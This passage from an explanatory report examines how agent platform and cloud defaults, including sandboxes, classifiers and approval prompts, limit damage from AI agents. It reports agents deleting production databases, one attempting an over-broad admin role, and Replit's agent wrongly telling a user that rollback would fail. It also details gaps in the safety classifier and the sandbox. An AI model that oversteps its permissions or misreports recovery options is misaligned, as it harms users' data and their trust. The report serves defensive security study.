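| Operating-system sandbox | The operating system | The agent damages files inside the boundary, or uses tools outside it |
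| Container | The operating system, around the whole agent | The agent damages any folder the user has shared with the container |
| Virtual machine | A separate operating system | The agent damages shared folders, or remote systems it can log in to |

Unlike instructions and approval prompts, a sandbox doesn't depend on somebody making the right judgment every time. Before running a command, the agent's software gives the operating system a list of folders that the command may change, and the operating system checks every attempted change against the list. The limits also apply to any program that the command starts, so a deletion outside those folders fails even if it's inside a script. For network access, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a proxy, a separate program that relays the command's traffic and blocks addresses the user hasn't approved.

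Some sandboxes cover only the commands an agent runs. A container surrounds the whole agent, including its built-in tools for editing files, and gives it a separate file system. But it still uses the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and Anthropic calls it the strongest separation. For accidental damage, the choice between a container and a virtual machine probably matters less than what the user shares with it. If the tea shop's owner shares their whole home folder with a container, the agent can still delete those files.

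Isolation also doesn't limit what a credential can do. If PocketOS's agent had run in a virtual machine that contained the Railway token and had an internet connection, Railway would still have deleted the volume. Preventing the deletion would have required keeping the token out of the machine or blocking the machine's connection to Railway.

The vendors' own cloud versions withhold some credentials from the agent by default. When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in the cloud, secrets are available during project setup, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work. Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and gives its agent narrower credentials for the repository.

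An agent can also affect systems outside its sandbox through an automated pipeline, which tests and deploys code whenever someone submits a change. Goel points out that these pipelines often hold production credentials that the agent lacks. A sandboxed agent with permission to submit code could therefore still change production systems by submitting the wrong code.

### What Claude Code and Codex allow by default

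Claude Code and Codex both let an agent edit the user's project freely, but they restrict its other actions differently. By default, Claude Code uses a second model, called a classifier, to review the agent's actions. Codex uses an operating-system sandbox and asks the user about exceptions. The table shows their settings on the user's own computer, as Anthropic described them in October and November 2026 and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described them in June.

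| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Off | On |
| Changing files in the project | Allowed | Allowed if the project is under version control |
| Changing files elsewhere | The classifier decides | The user decides |
| Commands that use the network | The classifier decides | The user decides |
| Who can approve an exception | The classifier, in most cases | The user |

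Claude Code used to ask the user by default before running commands or changing files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the classifier the default for individual and team subscribers, and later extended this to the other plans. Claude Code still starts in the older, manual mode when a script runs it with nobody present. In that case, it refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for something to approve it.

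Anthropic's published list of what the classifier should block includes production deployments, *terraform destroy*, and deleting any resource that holds data, unless the agent created the resource or the user named it. As written, these rules cover both the PocketOS and the DataTalks.Club deletions. They wouldn't have helped Grigorev, though, because the mode he was using skips the classifier as well as the prompts.

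The classifier also allows the agent to read the files where projects commonly keep their passwords and to send each credential to the service it belongs to. An agent with these defaults could find a Railway token and use it, much as PocketOS's agent did. The volume would then survive only if the classifier recognised the final request as a deletion nobody had asked for.

When Claude Code runs the classifier itself, it gives the classifier the user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but not the contents of files or web pages the agent has read. This prevents hostile text on a web page from influencing the classifier directly. But if a configuration file marks a volume as production, the classifier may not have that information.

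In Claude Code's auto mode, if the user writes "don't push" or asks to review changes before a deployment, the classifier treats that as a reason to block the action. But Claude Code doesn't store the instruction as a rule, so the protection can be lost if a long session is condensed to save space and the instruction is dropped. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to add a deny rule, which applies in every mode.

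Claude Code users can also switch on an operating-system sandbox. According to Anthropic, it covers shell commands but not the agent's own file tools or its connections to outside services. In May 2026, a sandboxed command could by default read nearly every file on the computer, including those containing credentials, but it could change only files in the project. Users can now block sandboxed commands from seeing specific credentials, but they have to list those credentials themselves.

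If Anthropic's server returns no classifier decision on an action, Claude Code blocks the action, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe principle. But if a missing component prevents the sandbox from starting, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. A developer who has turned the sandbox on could therefore lose its protection by moving to a new laptop that lacks the component. A setting that makes Claude Code exit when the sandbox can't start is off by default.

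By default, Codex's sandbox blocks network access and lets commands change files only in the project and in temporary folders. Within the project, it protects the folders that hold the code's version history and Codex's own settings. Protecting the history keeps a mistaken command from destroying the record needed to undo it. For projects without version control, Codex recommends read-only access. Keeping the agent from reading passwords elsewhere on the computer seems to take an extra setting, which OpenAI's *Sandbox* suggests for "local secrets".

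Under these defaults, PocketOS's agent would have needed the user's approval to send a request to Railway, because the request used the network. This might have saved the database, depending on how carefully the user read the approval prompt.

Codex can also call outside services through connected tools, and it always asks for approval before a call that the tool's maker has labelled destructive. This safeguard works only if the label is accurate. Users can turn off the sandbox and all approvals with a single option, which OpenAI nicknames "yolo" and recommends against.

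OpenAI applies stricter network rules to its own staff's use of Codex but prompts them less often. Staff must run Codex in the sandbox, and OpenAI limits the sites Codex can reach. Their approval requests go to an automatic reviewer, which is off by default for customers.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they seem to push back more when they have a whole plan to consider.

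To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 commands that the classifier allowed. Both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110.

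Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People in the field call this approval fatigue, meaning that users pay less attention to each prompt as the prompts become more frequent.

The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so the 13.6% probably understates how careful developers are with their own production systems. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping. Still, the gap is so large that the classifier would probably still do better if real developers were several times as attentive. The study doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. Gusto, which uses the classifier, reports at least one blocked action in about 10% of sessions but doesn't say how many blocks were mistaken.

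Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work they were doing.

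In one case at Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent from exceeding its task. Someone had asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account.

Many users turn off the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions. As of June 2026, about half of the command-line version's active users had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any program written in Python or JavaScript, which is close to allowing everything. Asking about each command by default may therefore protect people less than it appears to, because it drives some of them to a setting with no protection.

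A sandbox reduces permission prompts without removing the barrier, since the agent has to ask only when it needs to cross it. Suppose the tea shop's agent runs 200 commands in an afternoon, and ten of them need the network or a folder outside the project. The owner might see 200 prompts without a sandbox but only ten with one. Anthropic reports "drastically fewer permission prompts" with its sandbox on, but also calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new tool or website the agent needs. That is a reasonable explanation for leaving the sandbox off by default, though Codex turns its sandbox on by default.

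### What researchers propose and what products do

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared research on this problem with what companies sell. They reviewed 21 proposed systems, including MiniScope and Progent, that let individual users set an agent's permissions. For each, they recorded how a user states a rule, how the system turns the rule into something a program can apply, and how the system enforces it while the agent is working.

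They looked for three qualities:

- **Little work for the user.** Twelve systems let users write rules in plain language or predict the rules for them.
- **Precise rules.** Eleven define permissions formally, so that a rule has one exact meaning.
- **Predictable enforcement.** Twelve enforce the rules with ordinary program code or the user's own decisions, not a model's judgment.

None of the 21 systems fully achieves all three. A rule such as "don't touch anything important" illustrates the difficulty. The owner of the tea shop can write it in seconds, but a program can't enforce it until a person or a model has turned it into a list of volumes and commands, and that step can go wrong. Only six of the systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

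Michael and Roesner then tested five products in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (which works on files on the user's computer), Codex, and ChatGPT in its ordinary and agent modes. They set up each with a new account and gave it access to a test mailbox or folder where the product allowed this. They tried tasks under every available setting, then withdrew the permission and checked whether the product had lost access.

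The products tended towards one of two extremes. ChatGPT's ordinary mode required the user to approve every action covered by a permission and didn't let them approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser. The agent could open Gmail there without the approval required in ordinary mode.

The Claude chatbot didn't always ask for approval when its "Needs approval" setting was on. It created a draft email without asking the user, and the browser's log recorded that the action required no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. Users who chose "Needs approval" had good reason to believe that Claude would do nothing without their approval, and no other setting would make it always ask. This is a more serious problem than an unwanted draft, which does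 little harm.

Claude Cowork gave users no way in the app to withdraw permission to delete files. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened. Codex was clearer, with a visible switch for its automatic reviewer, but the switch applied to every tool in the session.

Five products from two companies are a small sample, and both companies change them often. Since the tests, Anthropic has moved further towards automatic review, and in October it announced it would make auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. Claude Code users can print the classifier's rules and often see which rule blocked an action. This partly addresses the complaint about opacity, but users still can't be sure how a model will apply a rule to a new case.

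### Personal assistants compared with operating systems

Coding agents have a project folder to stay in, but OpenClaw, an open-source assistant released in November 2025, is meant to work across a person's files, email, calendar and online accounts. It runs on the user's own computer, and users can extend it with "skills" that other people have written.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents face a problem that operating systems solved long ago. An operating system lets people run untrusted programs. To read a file, a program must send a request to the kernel, which checks the request and can refuse it. The paper compares the model to an untrusted user and its tools to the requests, and argues that the software around the model should do the kernel's job.

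Many AI assistants process the model's output, run tools and check file access with the same privileges, so a faulty tool could get around a check or even change it. Some of the checks are only written instructions to the model.

Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar assistants: IronClaw, built with security as the priority; Nanobot, built to keep the code short; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's protective wrapper around OpenClaw. They tried up to 16 kinds of misuse on each and monitored what actually happened from within the operating system. They counted a protection as failed if it failed in any of three attempts.

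| Assistant | Sandbox in the test | Failures | Failures in the five sandbox tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | None, as by default | 16 of 16 | 5 |
| IronClaw | Around individual tools | 7 of 12 | 1 |
| Nanobot | On, though off by default | 7 of 15 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | Around the whole assistant | 11 of 16 | 1 |

The totals differ because some tests didn't apply to every assistant. The last column covers attempts to reach things a sandbox should protect, such as stored credentials and the assistant's own program files. The three assistants with a sandbox did far better on these than OpenClaw. But Nanobot's developers leave its sandbox off by default so that the assistant works the same way on Windows, macOS and Linux. The researchers turned it on because the project recommends doing so, which means Nanobot's result doesn't reflect a fresh installation.

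All four assistants failed to keep one user's information from another user, and all four would send messages to people outside the conversation. They also put every tool's output into one shared conversation without separating it, so an error in one tool's output can affect everything the assistant does next. Sandboxes don't help much because the information is already inside the sandbox.

These tests used deliberate misuse, but they are also relevant to accidents. Where a protection failed, only the model's own judgment could have stopped the action, so an assistant that misunderstood an innocent request could have done the same thing.

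The researchers ran most of the tests with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, and repeated them with other models on OpenClaw and IronClaw. They conclude that the choice of model made little difference to a substantial part of the results. This fits IronClaw, which failed 7 tests with Qwen3.5 and 6 with GPT-5.5. But OpenClaw's failures fell from 16 to 5, although the researchers didn't adapt their requests to get around GPT-5.5's refusals. OpenClaw had so few other barriers that its safety depended heavily on the user's choice of model.

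Pirch and colleagues recommend that assistants borrow more from operating systems:

- The software around the model should check every sensitive action, whatever the model has decided.
- Each skill should have only the permissions it needs. A weather skill, for example, has no need to read email.
- Each tool should receive only the information required for its step.
- Limits on network access should cover every route, including email and chat.
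- The assistant should be able to add to its logs but not alter them.

They also argue that a typical user shouldn't need expert knowledge to be reasonably safe, so these protections should be on from the start. Several already exist in at least one of the four assistants, and combining them would take no new research. Separating information between tools is harder, since an assistant is useful largely because it can combine information from sources such as email and a calendar. Permissions for each skill could also bring back approval fatigue if the assistant has to ask about every one.

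### When development and production share a database

A sandbox on the developer's computer is little help if the agent ordinarily works on live data. This problem led to the Replit deletion of July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with Replit's agent. The agent was working on the development version, where changes are supposed to be safe to try, but it could also change the production database.

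Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never be possible. In the posts that Fortune quotes, he doesn't explain whether the two versions shared a database or had separate ones that the agent could access. Either arrangement removes the main benefit of a development version.

The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature, which restores an earlier state, wouldn't work in this case, but he recovered the data by hand. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed. After a deletion, people should check the platform's own recovery tools before accepting an agent's claim that the data can't be recovered.

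Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases. It also improved rollback and began work on a mode that lets the agent discuss and plan changes but not make them. The automatic separation is the most valuable of the three because it protects customers who have never thought about the problem, while the planning mode helps only those who remember to select it.

An application usually finds its database through an environment variable that holds the address and password. If development and production use the same value, every trial runs on live data. Suppose the tea shop's agent runs tests that begin by emptying the database, a common way to start from a known state. The shop loses its real orders if the database is shared, but only made-up orders, which the tests can recreate, if development has its own. This was also the difference that mattered in the replication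 by Wang and colleagues.

A separate development database needs its own storage and maintenance, and invented data may not reveal errors that real data would. That limitation tempts developers to copy customers' records into development, where more people and programs can read them. Some changes also have to reach production. If the shop adds a field for gift messages, the live database needs that field too, and an agent that adds it there needs production access at least briefly.

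The environments also need separate credentials. Using a staging environment didn't protect PocketOS, because the agent's token also worked in production. Customers can check their own setup by opening a terminal in the development environment, as an agent would, and trying to read something harmless from production, which will fail if the two are separate.

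## Why do platforms ship permissive defaults?

Saltzer and Schroeder preferred defaults that refuse access partly because people notice a mistaken refusal quickly. That gives a company trying to win customers a reason to avoid such defaults. A developer who gets a permission error ten minutes after signing up may try a competitor, while one whose agent has too much access probably won't notice for months.

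### A quick first success

In its guide to the AgentCore starter toolkit, AWS advertises "Instant Setup" as the benefit of letting the toolkit create an agent's role, and promises that "One command creates everything you need". Its advice on narrowing the role comes much later, for developers moving to production. Unit 42 concluded that the toolkit's defaults favour easy deployment over least privilege.

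Ease of use explains why the toolkit creates a role automatically, but not why that role was so broad. The toolkit has the agent's name, so it could have filled in narrower limits without extra input from the developer. In the same guide, AWS limits another role, which builds the agent's container image, to a single repository. Perhaps a wildcard was less work for the toolkit's makers and less likely to fail when a developer added something new.

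MongoDB, whose database software many customers install on their own servers, grew in a similar way. Ottenheimer, in *New MongoDB 3.6 Security Features*, credits its wide adoption to flexibility and to users who "appreciate the ease of installation and use". Before version 3.6, some installations accepted connections from any network, and the software did not require a password. This let an application on another machine connect immediately, but it also let in anyone else who found the server. *NoSQL Breakdown*, a study of several databases of this kind, found that most grant access without any authentication by default.

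### Buyers who can't see what they are paying for

*The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review in *Science* by Anderson and Moore, explains why competition often doesn't reward the safer product. A platform company has to attract outside developers as well as customers, and strict security makes the developers' work harder. Customers also reward new features and being first to market. Anderson and Moore therefore call the approach of "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many markets.

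They also apply the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to software security. Suppose a town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500, but nobody will sell a good car at that price, so the good cars leave the market and the price falls to about $1,000. Software buyers can't measure security either, so they won't pay extra for it, and vendors have little reason to invest in it.

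One hosting platform might charge $20 a month, while another charges $25 and keeps backups that survive the deletion of the original. Both dashboards list recent backups. A customer who sees no difference chooses the cheaper platform, so the more careful company must either lose the sale or cut its price to $20.

The comparison with used cars is imperfect because vendors document many of their defaults. PocketOS, for example, could have read Railway's warning that wiping a volume deletes its backups. But buyers have to know what to look for, and documentation can give conflicting impressions, as AWS's pages on deleted databases do.

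Anderson and Moore also argue that systems are especially prone to failure when the person guarding them doesn't suffer from the failure. In their example of card fraud, American banks generally had to refund a disputed transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could mostly avoid refunds by insisting that their cash machines were secure. The British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and became careless. Banks in the two countries differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

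The same split exists in hosting. When PocketOS's bookings disappeared, Crane and the rental businesses bore the loss, not Railway. But Railway's reputation was at risk, and it changed its API within days of Crane's public complaint. Vendors seem to have a much stronger incentive to make defaults safer once a failure becomes visible, but that is too late to protect the first customer affected.

### Scripts that depend on the old behaviour

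Once customers have automated their work, a vendor can't tighten a default without breaking some of their scripts. Railway's API used to run any authenticated command immediately, and Abdelwahab calls that behaviour "the contract" that deployment scripts relied on.

Suppose the tea shop has a script that creates a storage bucket for product photos and then makes it public so the website can show them. In April 2023, AWS began blocking public access to new buckets by default. The script's second step now fails with an "Access Denied" error, and the photos stay off the website until someone edits the script. AWS (2022) warned customers four months ahead that they might have to update their scripts and templates.

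Compatibility probably also explains why vendors tend to tighten defaults in the console before the API, as AWS did with deletion protection for databases. A person filling in a form can see that an option has changed, whereas a script that omits the option starts to behave differently and its owner may not notice.

This defence is stronger for some defaults than for others. Removing permissions from existing tokens would break any script that relies on those permissions. But adding a delay before erasure, as Railway did, leaves most existing behaviour unchanged.

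### What independent copies cost

Unlike a snapshot, an independent backup needs at least one full copy of the data. At $0.02 per GB per month, a full copy of a 100 GB volume costs $2 a month. That is trivial for the tea shop, but a platform with 100,000 volumes of that size would pay $200,000 a month. The platform could absorb the cost, raise its prices or add a charge that customers didn't ask for. Instaclustr turned off soft delete on its backup storage for a similar reason.

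Still, storage costs are only part of the explanation. Railway and AWS were already storing the hidden copies that let PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recover their data. Showing customers those copies would have required some design work but little extra storage. Storage costs also can't explain broad tokens, because a narrow token takes up no more space than a broad one.

### Interfaces built for engineers

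Abdelwahab also writes that Railway spent its first five years building for engineers, but many customers now arrive through an agent and have a much wider range of experience. He says "the assumptions the API was built on are getting stretched as a result." In his view, a person who runs a command knows why, while an agent acts on its interpretation of the task, which can drift.

This fits Railway's tokens fairly well. An experienced engineer might consider a token's scope, while a newcomer is more likely to take what Abdelwahab calls "the path of least resistance". It fits the deletion command less well because, although agents made that old weakness much easier to hit, antjanlaban lost a volume through it apparently without using one.

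### Why customers keep the defaults

Permissive defaults matter largely because customers don't routinely change their settings. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants, that compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the average difference was about 27 percentage points. If 40 in 100 customers would turn on deletion protection when it is off by default, an effect of that size would mean 67 in 100 have it when it is on by default.

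Results varied widely around that average. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 datasets, no clear effect in ten and a negative effect in two. Almost all of the variation (98%) came from real differences between the studies rather than from chance. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) points out that the factors examined in the meta-analysis reduced this variance by only 6.7%. The researchers also searched mainly for health, environmental and consumer decisions, so the 27-point average may not apply to cloud settings. The effect could well be larger for an API, where a developer who omits a parameter may never learn that there was a choice.

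Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults work better when people take them as a recommendation. This seems particularly relevant to cloud tools, where a developer could reasonably assume that AWS recommends a role its own toolkit creates. However, AWS told Unit 42 that nobody should use the role in production.

Research on people who run computer systems supports the same conclusion. For *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations*, Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues (2018) interviewed six operators by online chat and used their answers to design a survey. They analysed responses from 221 current and former operators, collected in July and August 2017.

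- 170 operators (77%) said they had made a configuration mistake that affected security. When the survey listed specific mistakes, the number rose to 196 (89%).
- 68 (31%) said that at least one of their mistakes had led to a security incident.
- Among causes to do with the systems themselves, operators chose the use of defaults most often.
- Many also blamed a lack of knowledge (79%) or one person having sole responsibility (77%).

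One interviewee, a former database administrator, said that with a new system, "getting it working is usually more important" than finding out which switches make it secure. Interviewees described mistakes such as keeping backups on the same drive as the live system. They rarely brought up defaults themselves, and the researchers suspect that operators see relying on defaults as a personal failure.

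The respondents were volunteers, mostly in Europe, recalling their own mistakes. The survey is good evidence that such mistakes are common, but it can't show how many of them a safer default would have prevented.

People don't always change an insecure setting, even after an attack. Victor Gevers, a researcher who helped victims of attacks on open MongoDB databases, told SecurityWeek that some administrators restored their data without fixing the problem (*MongoDB Tightens Security Amid New Database Attacks*). Attackers then hit those databases again.

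### When strict defaults backfire

The best argument for permissive defaults is that people abandon strict ones. A user who can't get anything done may grant full access in frustration, which exposes them far more than a moderately permissive default would have.

The tea shop example shows roughly when this happens. The shop's agent needs two of the 24 possible permissions. Suppose a strict default grants none, and a fraction *p* of users respond by granting all 24 while everyone else grants two. The average is then 24*p* + 2(1 − *p*). A looser default that grants all four permissions on the staging database would let the agent work immediately. The two defaults give the same average when *p* is 1/11, or about 9%. If more users than that grant everything, the looser default leaves fewer permissions on average. Permissions differ in how dangerous they are, but the calculation suggests that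 a small minority of frustrated users can undo the benefit of a strict default.

There is good evidence that people do respond this way. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) examined what administrators did when legitimate requests were denied. In 38.1% of the cases, the fix introduced a security misconfiguration, often because administrators loosened settings by trial and error until the request went through. Claude Code users who bypass its permission prompts may be doing much the same.

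MongoDB's network default is another example. Since version 3.6, the server accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Developers often put the database and the application in separate containers, which count as separate machines, so the default blocks a common setup. Morag (2026), in *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back*, found 763 container images on Docker Hub, a public image library, that configured MongoDB to accept connections from any address. Most had only a few hundred downloads, but two widely used projects had more than 15,000 each. The setting becomes dangerous when someone also opens the container's port to outside traffic and leaves authentication off.

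The often repeated claim that MongoDB users changed a safe default rests on weaker evidence than it seems to. In December 2015, Security Affairs reported that John Matherly, who runs Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, had found 5,000 more open MongoDB databases than in July. Many ran version 3.0, and Matherly inferred that "a lot of people" were changing the safe default. But according to MongoDB's *Network and Configuration Hardening*, only the official packages for two families of Linux had that default at the time. People who installed version 3.0 another way could have had an open server without changing anything.

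These findings don't establish that permissive defaults are safer overall. The study of administrators covered people who had already encountered a refusal, and it had no comparison group that started with broad access. It also attributed much of the trial and error to error messages that gave administrators too little information. A strict default should work better if the error message includes the missing permission and the narrowest way to grant it.

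Vendors could do more to make it easy for customers to allow only the access they need. MongoDB's *Bind to localhost by default* (2017), the ticket that records the change, includes a plan for a startup warning that explains why outside connections fail and what to do about it. The same ticket added a switch to accept connections on every address, which is easier than working out the one address the application needs. Google advises customers to make exceptions to its stricter policies as narrow as possible, but the command in its instructions for disabling a policy removes it for the whole organisation.

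### Three vendors that reversed a default

AWS, Google and MongoDB have each replaced a permissive default with a stricter one.

| | Amazon S3 | Google Cloud | MongoDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | April 2023 | May 2024 | Late 2017 |
| Earlier default | Buckets were private, but a single policy could make one public | Default service accounts received the Editor role | Some installations accepted connections from any network |
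| New default | AWS rejects policies that grant public access | These accounts receive no role automatically | The server accepts connections only from its own machine |
| What it covers | New buckets | New organisations | Version 3.6 and later |
| Can customers undo it? | Yes, with a separate permission | Yes, if they manage the organisation's policies | Yes, with one setting |

In AWS's *Heads-Up*, Jeff Barr writes that Amazon S3 would block public access to new buckets by default so that the company's "latest best practices" took effect automatically. He doesn't mention any incident. AWS had offered the block since 2018 and had already made it the default in the console, so buckets created through the API were the last to get it. Barr writes that most applications don't need public buckets, which suggests that AWS expected the change to break relatively few scripts.

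The new default helps protect against an agent's mistakes because removing the block requires a separate permission. An agent that can edit a bucket's policy but lacks that permission can't accidentally make a new bucket public. AWS's announcements include no figures for public buckets before or after the change, so they don't show whether exposure fell.

Google Cloud used to grant the Editor role automatically, a default that De Burgh and Kapoor (2024) call "overly-permissive" in *Introducing stronger default Org Policies for our customers*. They present ending this grant as part of a continuing effort to help customers start with good security, and they don't cite an incident. Google Cloud's documentation describes the original configuration of a new organisation as "characterized by unrestricted access". The Editor role lets its holders create and delete resources in most Google Cloud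 services, so ending the automatic grant limits accidents as well as attacks. The same package of policies stops users from creating long-lived keys for service accounts, a type of credential an agent might find in a file.

Google has published no measure of the effect in either place, and existing organisations kept their old settings. Those settings can complicate other security changes. Cloud Build, Google's service for building software, used to run under an account that could reach any storage bucket in the project. In mid-2024, Google Cloud switched builds in new projects to the Compute Engine default service account to improve security. But in an older organisation that still gives this account the Editor role, a new project's builds may have more permissions than they would have had before.

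Anderson and Moore predicted that platform vendors would neglect security while growing and later add too much of it to lock customers in. AWS and Google tightened these defaults only after becoming very large. But customers can switch off the stricter defaults, which don't make it harder to move to a competitor.

Attacks on open MongoDB databases preceded this reversal. Attackers compromised more than 33,000 of them within weeks around the start of 2017, according to SecurityWeek. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) reported a scan that found about 56,000 MongoDB servers, half of them held to ransom. Rapid7 also noted that most of the cloud hosts it listed offered no ready-made system images with secure defaults for such databases.

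The winter attacks are a more plausible trigger for the new default than the later wave that SecurityWeek credits, which hit over 26,000 databases in about a week ending on 2 September 2017. MongoDB described the change as part of a development release in a ticket summary dated 17 May, more than three months before that wave, though it referred only to "unauthorized access" in general. MongoDB also already knew that the safer setting was workable, because it had shipped it in its most popular Linux packages for several years.

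MongoDB is the only one of the three with usable figures on what happened next. In July 2015, Matherly found nearly 30,000 databases without authentication, and Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid* put the data exposed on such servers at 595 terabytes. In January 2026, Morag also used the Shodan search engine and found about 3,100 servers without access restrictions, 1,416 of which had already lost their data to attackers. The number of unprotected servers found had fallen by roughly 90%, even though Morag found more than 200,000 MongoDB servers online in total.

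The new default probably contributed to this fall but can't explain all of it, because it restricts the network without requiring a password. MongoDB's technology chief, Eliot Horowitz, said that if customers turn on networking without authentication, "we can't help you at that point". Most of the 200,000 servers were reachable but had some form of access control, so their owners or hosts must have done more than accept the network default. MongoDB's own hosted service, which comes with security already configured, may account for many of them. The attacks presumably also drove some owners to add passwords or shut their servers down. A breakdown of the 3,100 open servers by version would help to separate old installations from newer ones that somebody had deliberately opened, but Morag doesn't give one.

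## How much of the damage in agent failures is due to defaults?

An agent that deletes the wrong database has made a mistake, whatever the platform's settings. The claim to test is that the customer would have lost less if the agent had made the same mistake under different defaults. The claim that defaults cause agents to make mistakes is separate and would need different evidence.

If an agent makes *q* destructive mistakes in every 1,000 tasks and each causes an average loss of *L*, the expected loss over those tasks is *q* × *L*. A model with better judgment lowers *q*, while an undo period or an independent backup lowers *L*. In the tea shop example, one mistaken deletion lost the shop 3,840 orders under permissive defaults and at most 130 under strict ones, roughly 30 times fewer. To get the same reduction from a better model alone, the owner would need one that makes this mistake about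 30 times less often.

The publicised incidents mostly support the claim that defaults are responsible for much of the damage, but they are not enough to estimate the proportion. Changing one default would probably have prevented most of the loss at PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and Replit, and in a fourth case from July 2026. Three other widely reported cases are harder to judge, and one of them may not have involved an agent.

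### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system behind Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to four unnamed people quoted in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" without giving its length, and says it affected one service in one of 39 regions.

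Amazon blames the engineer's access role, which had "broader permissions than expected", and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. That is probably true, and it supports the claim about settings, because the role determined how far the damage could spread, whoever made the mistake.

It is less clear that a default was at fault in the deletion involving Amazon's AI tool Kiro. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, so Kiro could do whatever the engineer could. They also said that the engineer did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. If so, the engineer either approved the deletion or had turned the requests off, and neither Amazon nor the newspaper reports which.

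Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production. The Stack pointed out that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for agents.

The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The two sides therefore seem to disagree mainly about which part of the company had the problem.

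Amazon gave a similar explanation in March 2026, after outages on its shopping website and app. According to Nolan, it said that the one incident involving AI had another cause, and that its systems had let a user error have "broader impact than it should have". An internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting about them. Amazon may have understated AI's role, but it still acknowledged that its systems did too little to limit the effects of a mistake.

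### The Supabase database

On 28 July 2026, a developer working on a personal website gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to its production database at Supabase, a database hosting company. The agent wiped all 22 tables within about ten minutes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) and Antipov's fuller account, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), both come from the developer's Reddit post.

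The agent was using Prisma, a database tool, to repair the database's structure. Developers change a database's structure through migrations, which are files of commands that run in order. To plan a new migration, older versions of Prisma replay all the earlier ones in a scratch copy called a shadow database. Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. The agent entered the production database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma emptied the production database.

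Prisma then rebuilt the tables, now empty, from an outdated set of migrations. It didn't recreate the tables for blog posts and API keys because the old migrations didn't include them. The site lost almost 130 entries about software tools, along with its users and reviews. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources but still had to rebuild part of the site.

Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow that, so the customer has to supply an address. Entering one address in the wrong field is then enough to erase a live database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes this risk and calls such losses "tool failures" instead of agent failures. Will Madden, who leads the team behind Prisma, was promoting a new version without a shadow database, so he had a reason to criticise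 the old design. But he was also criticising his own company's product, which makes the admission more credible.

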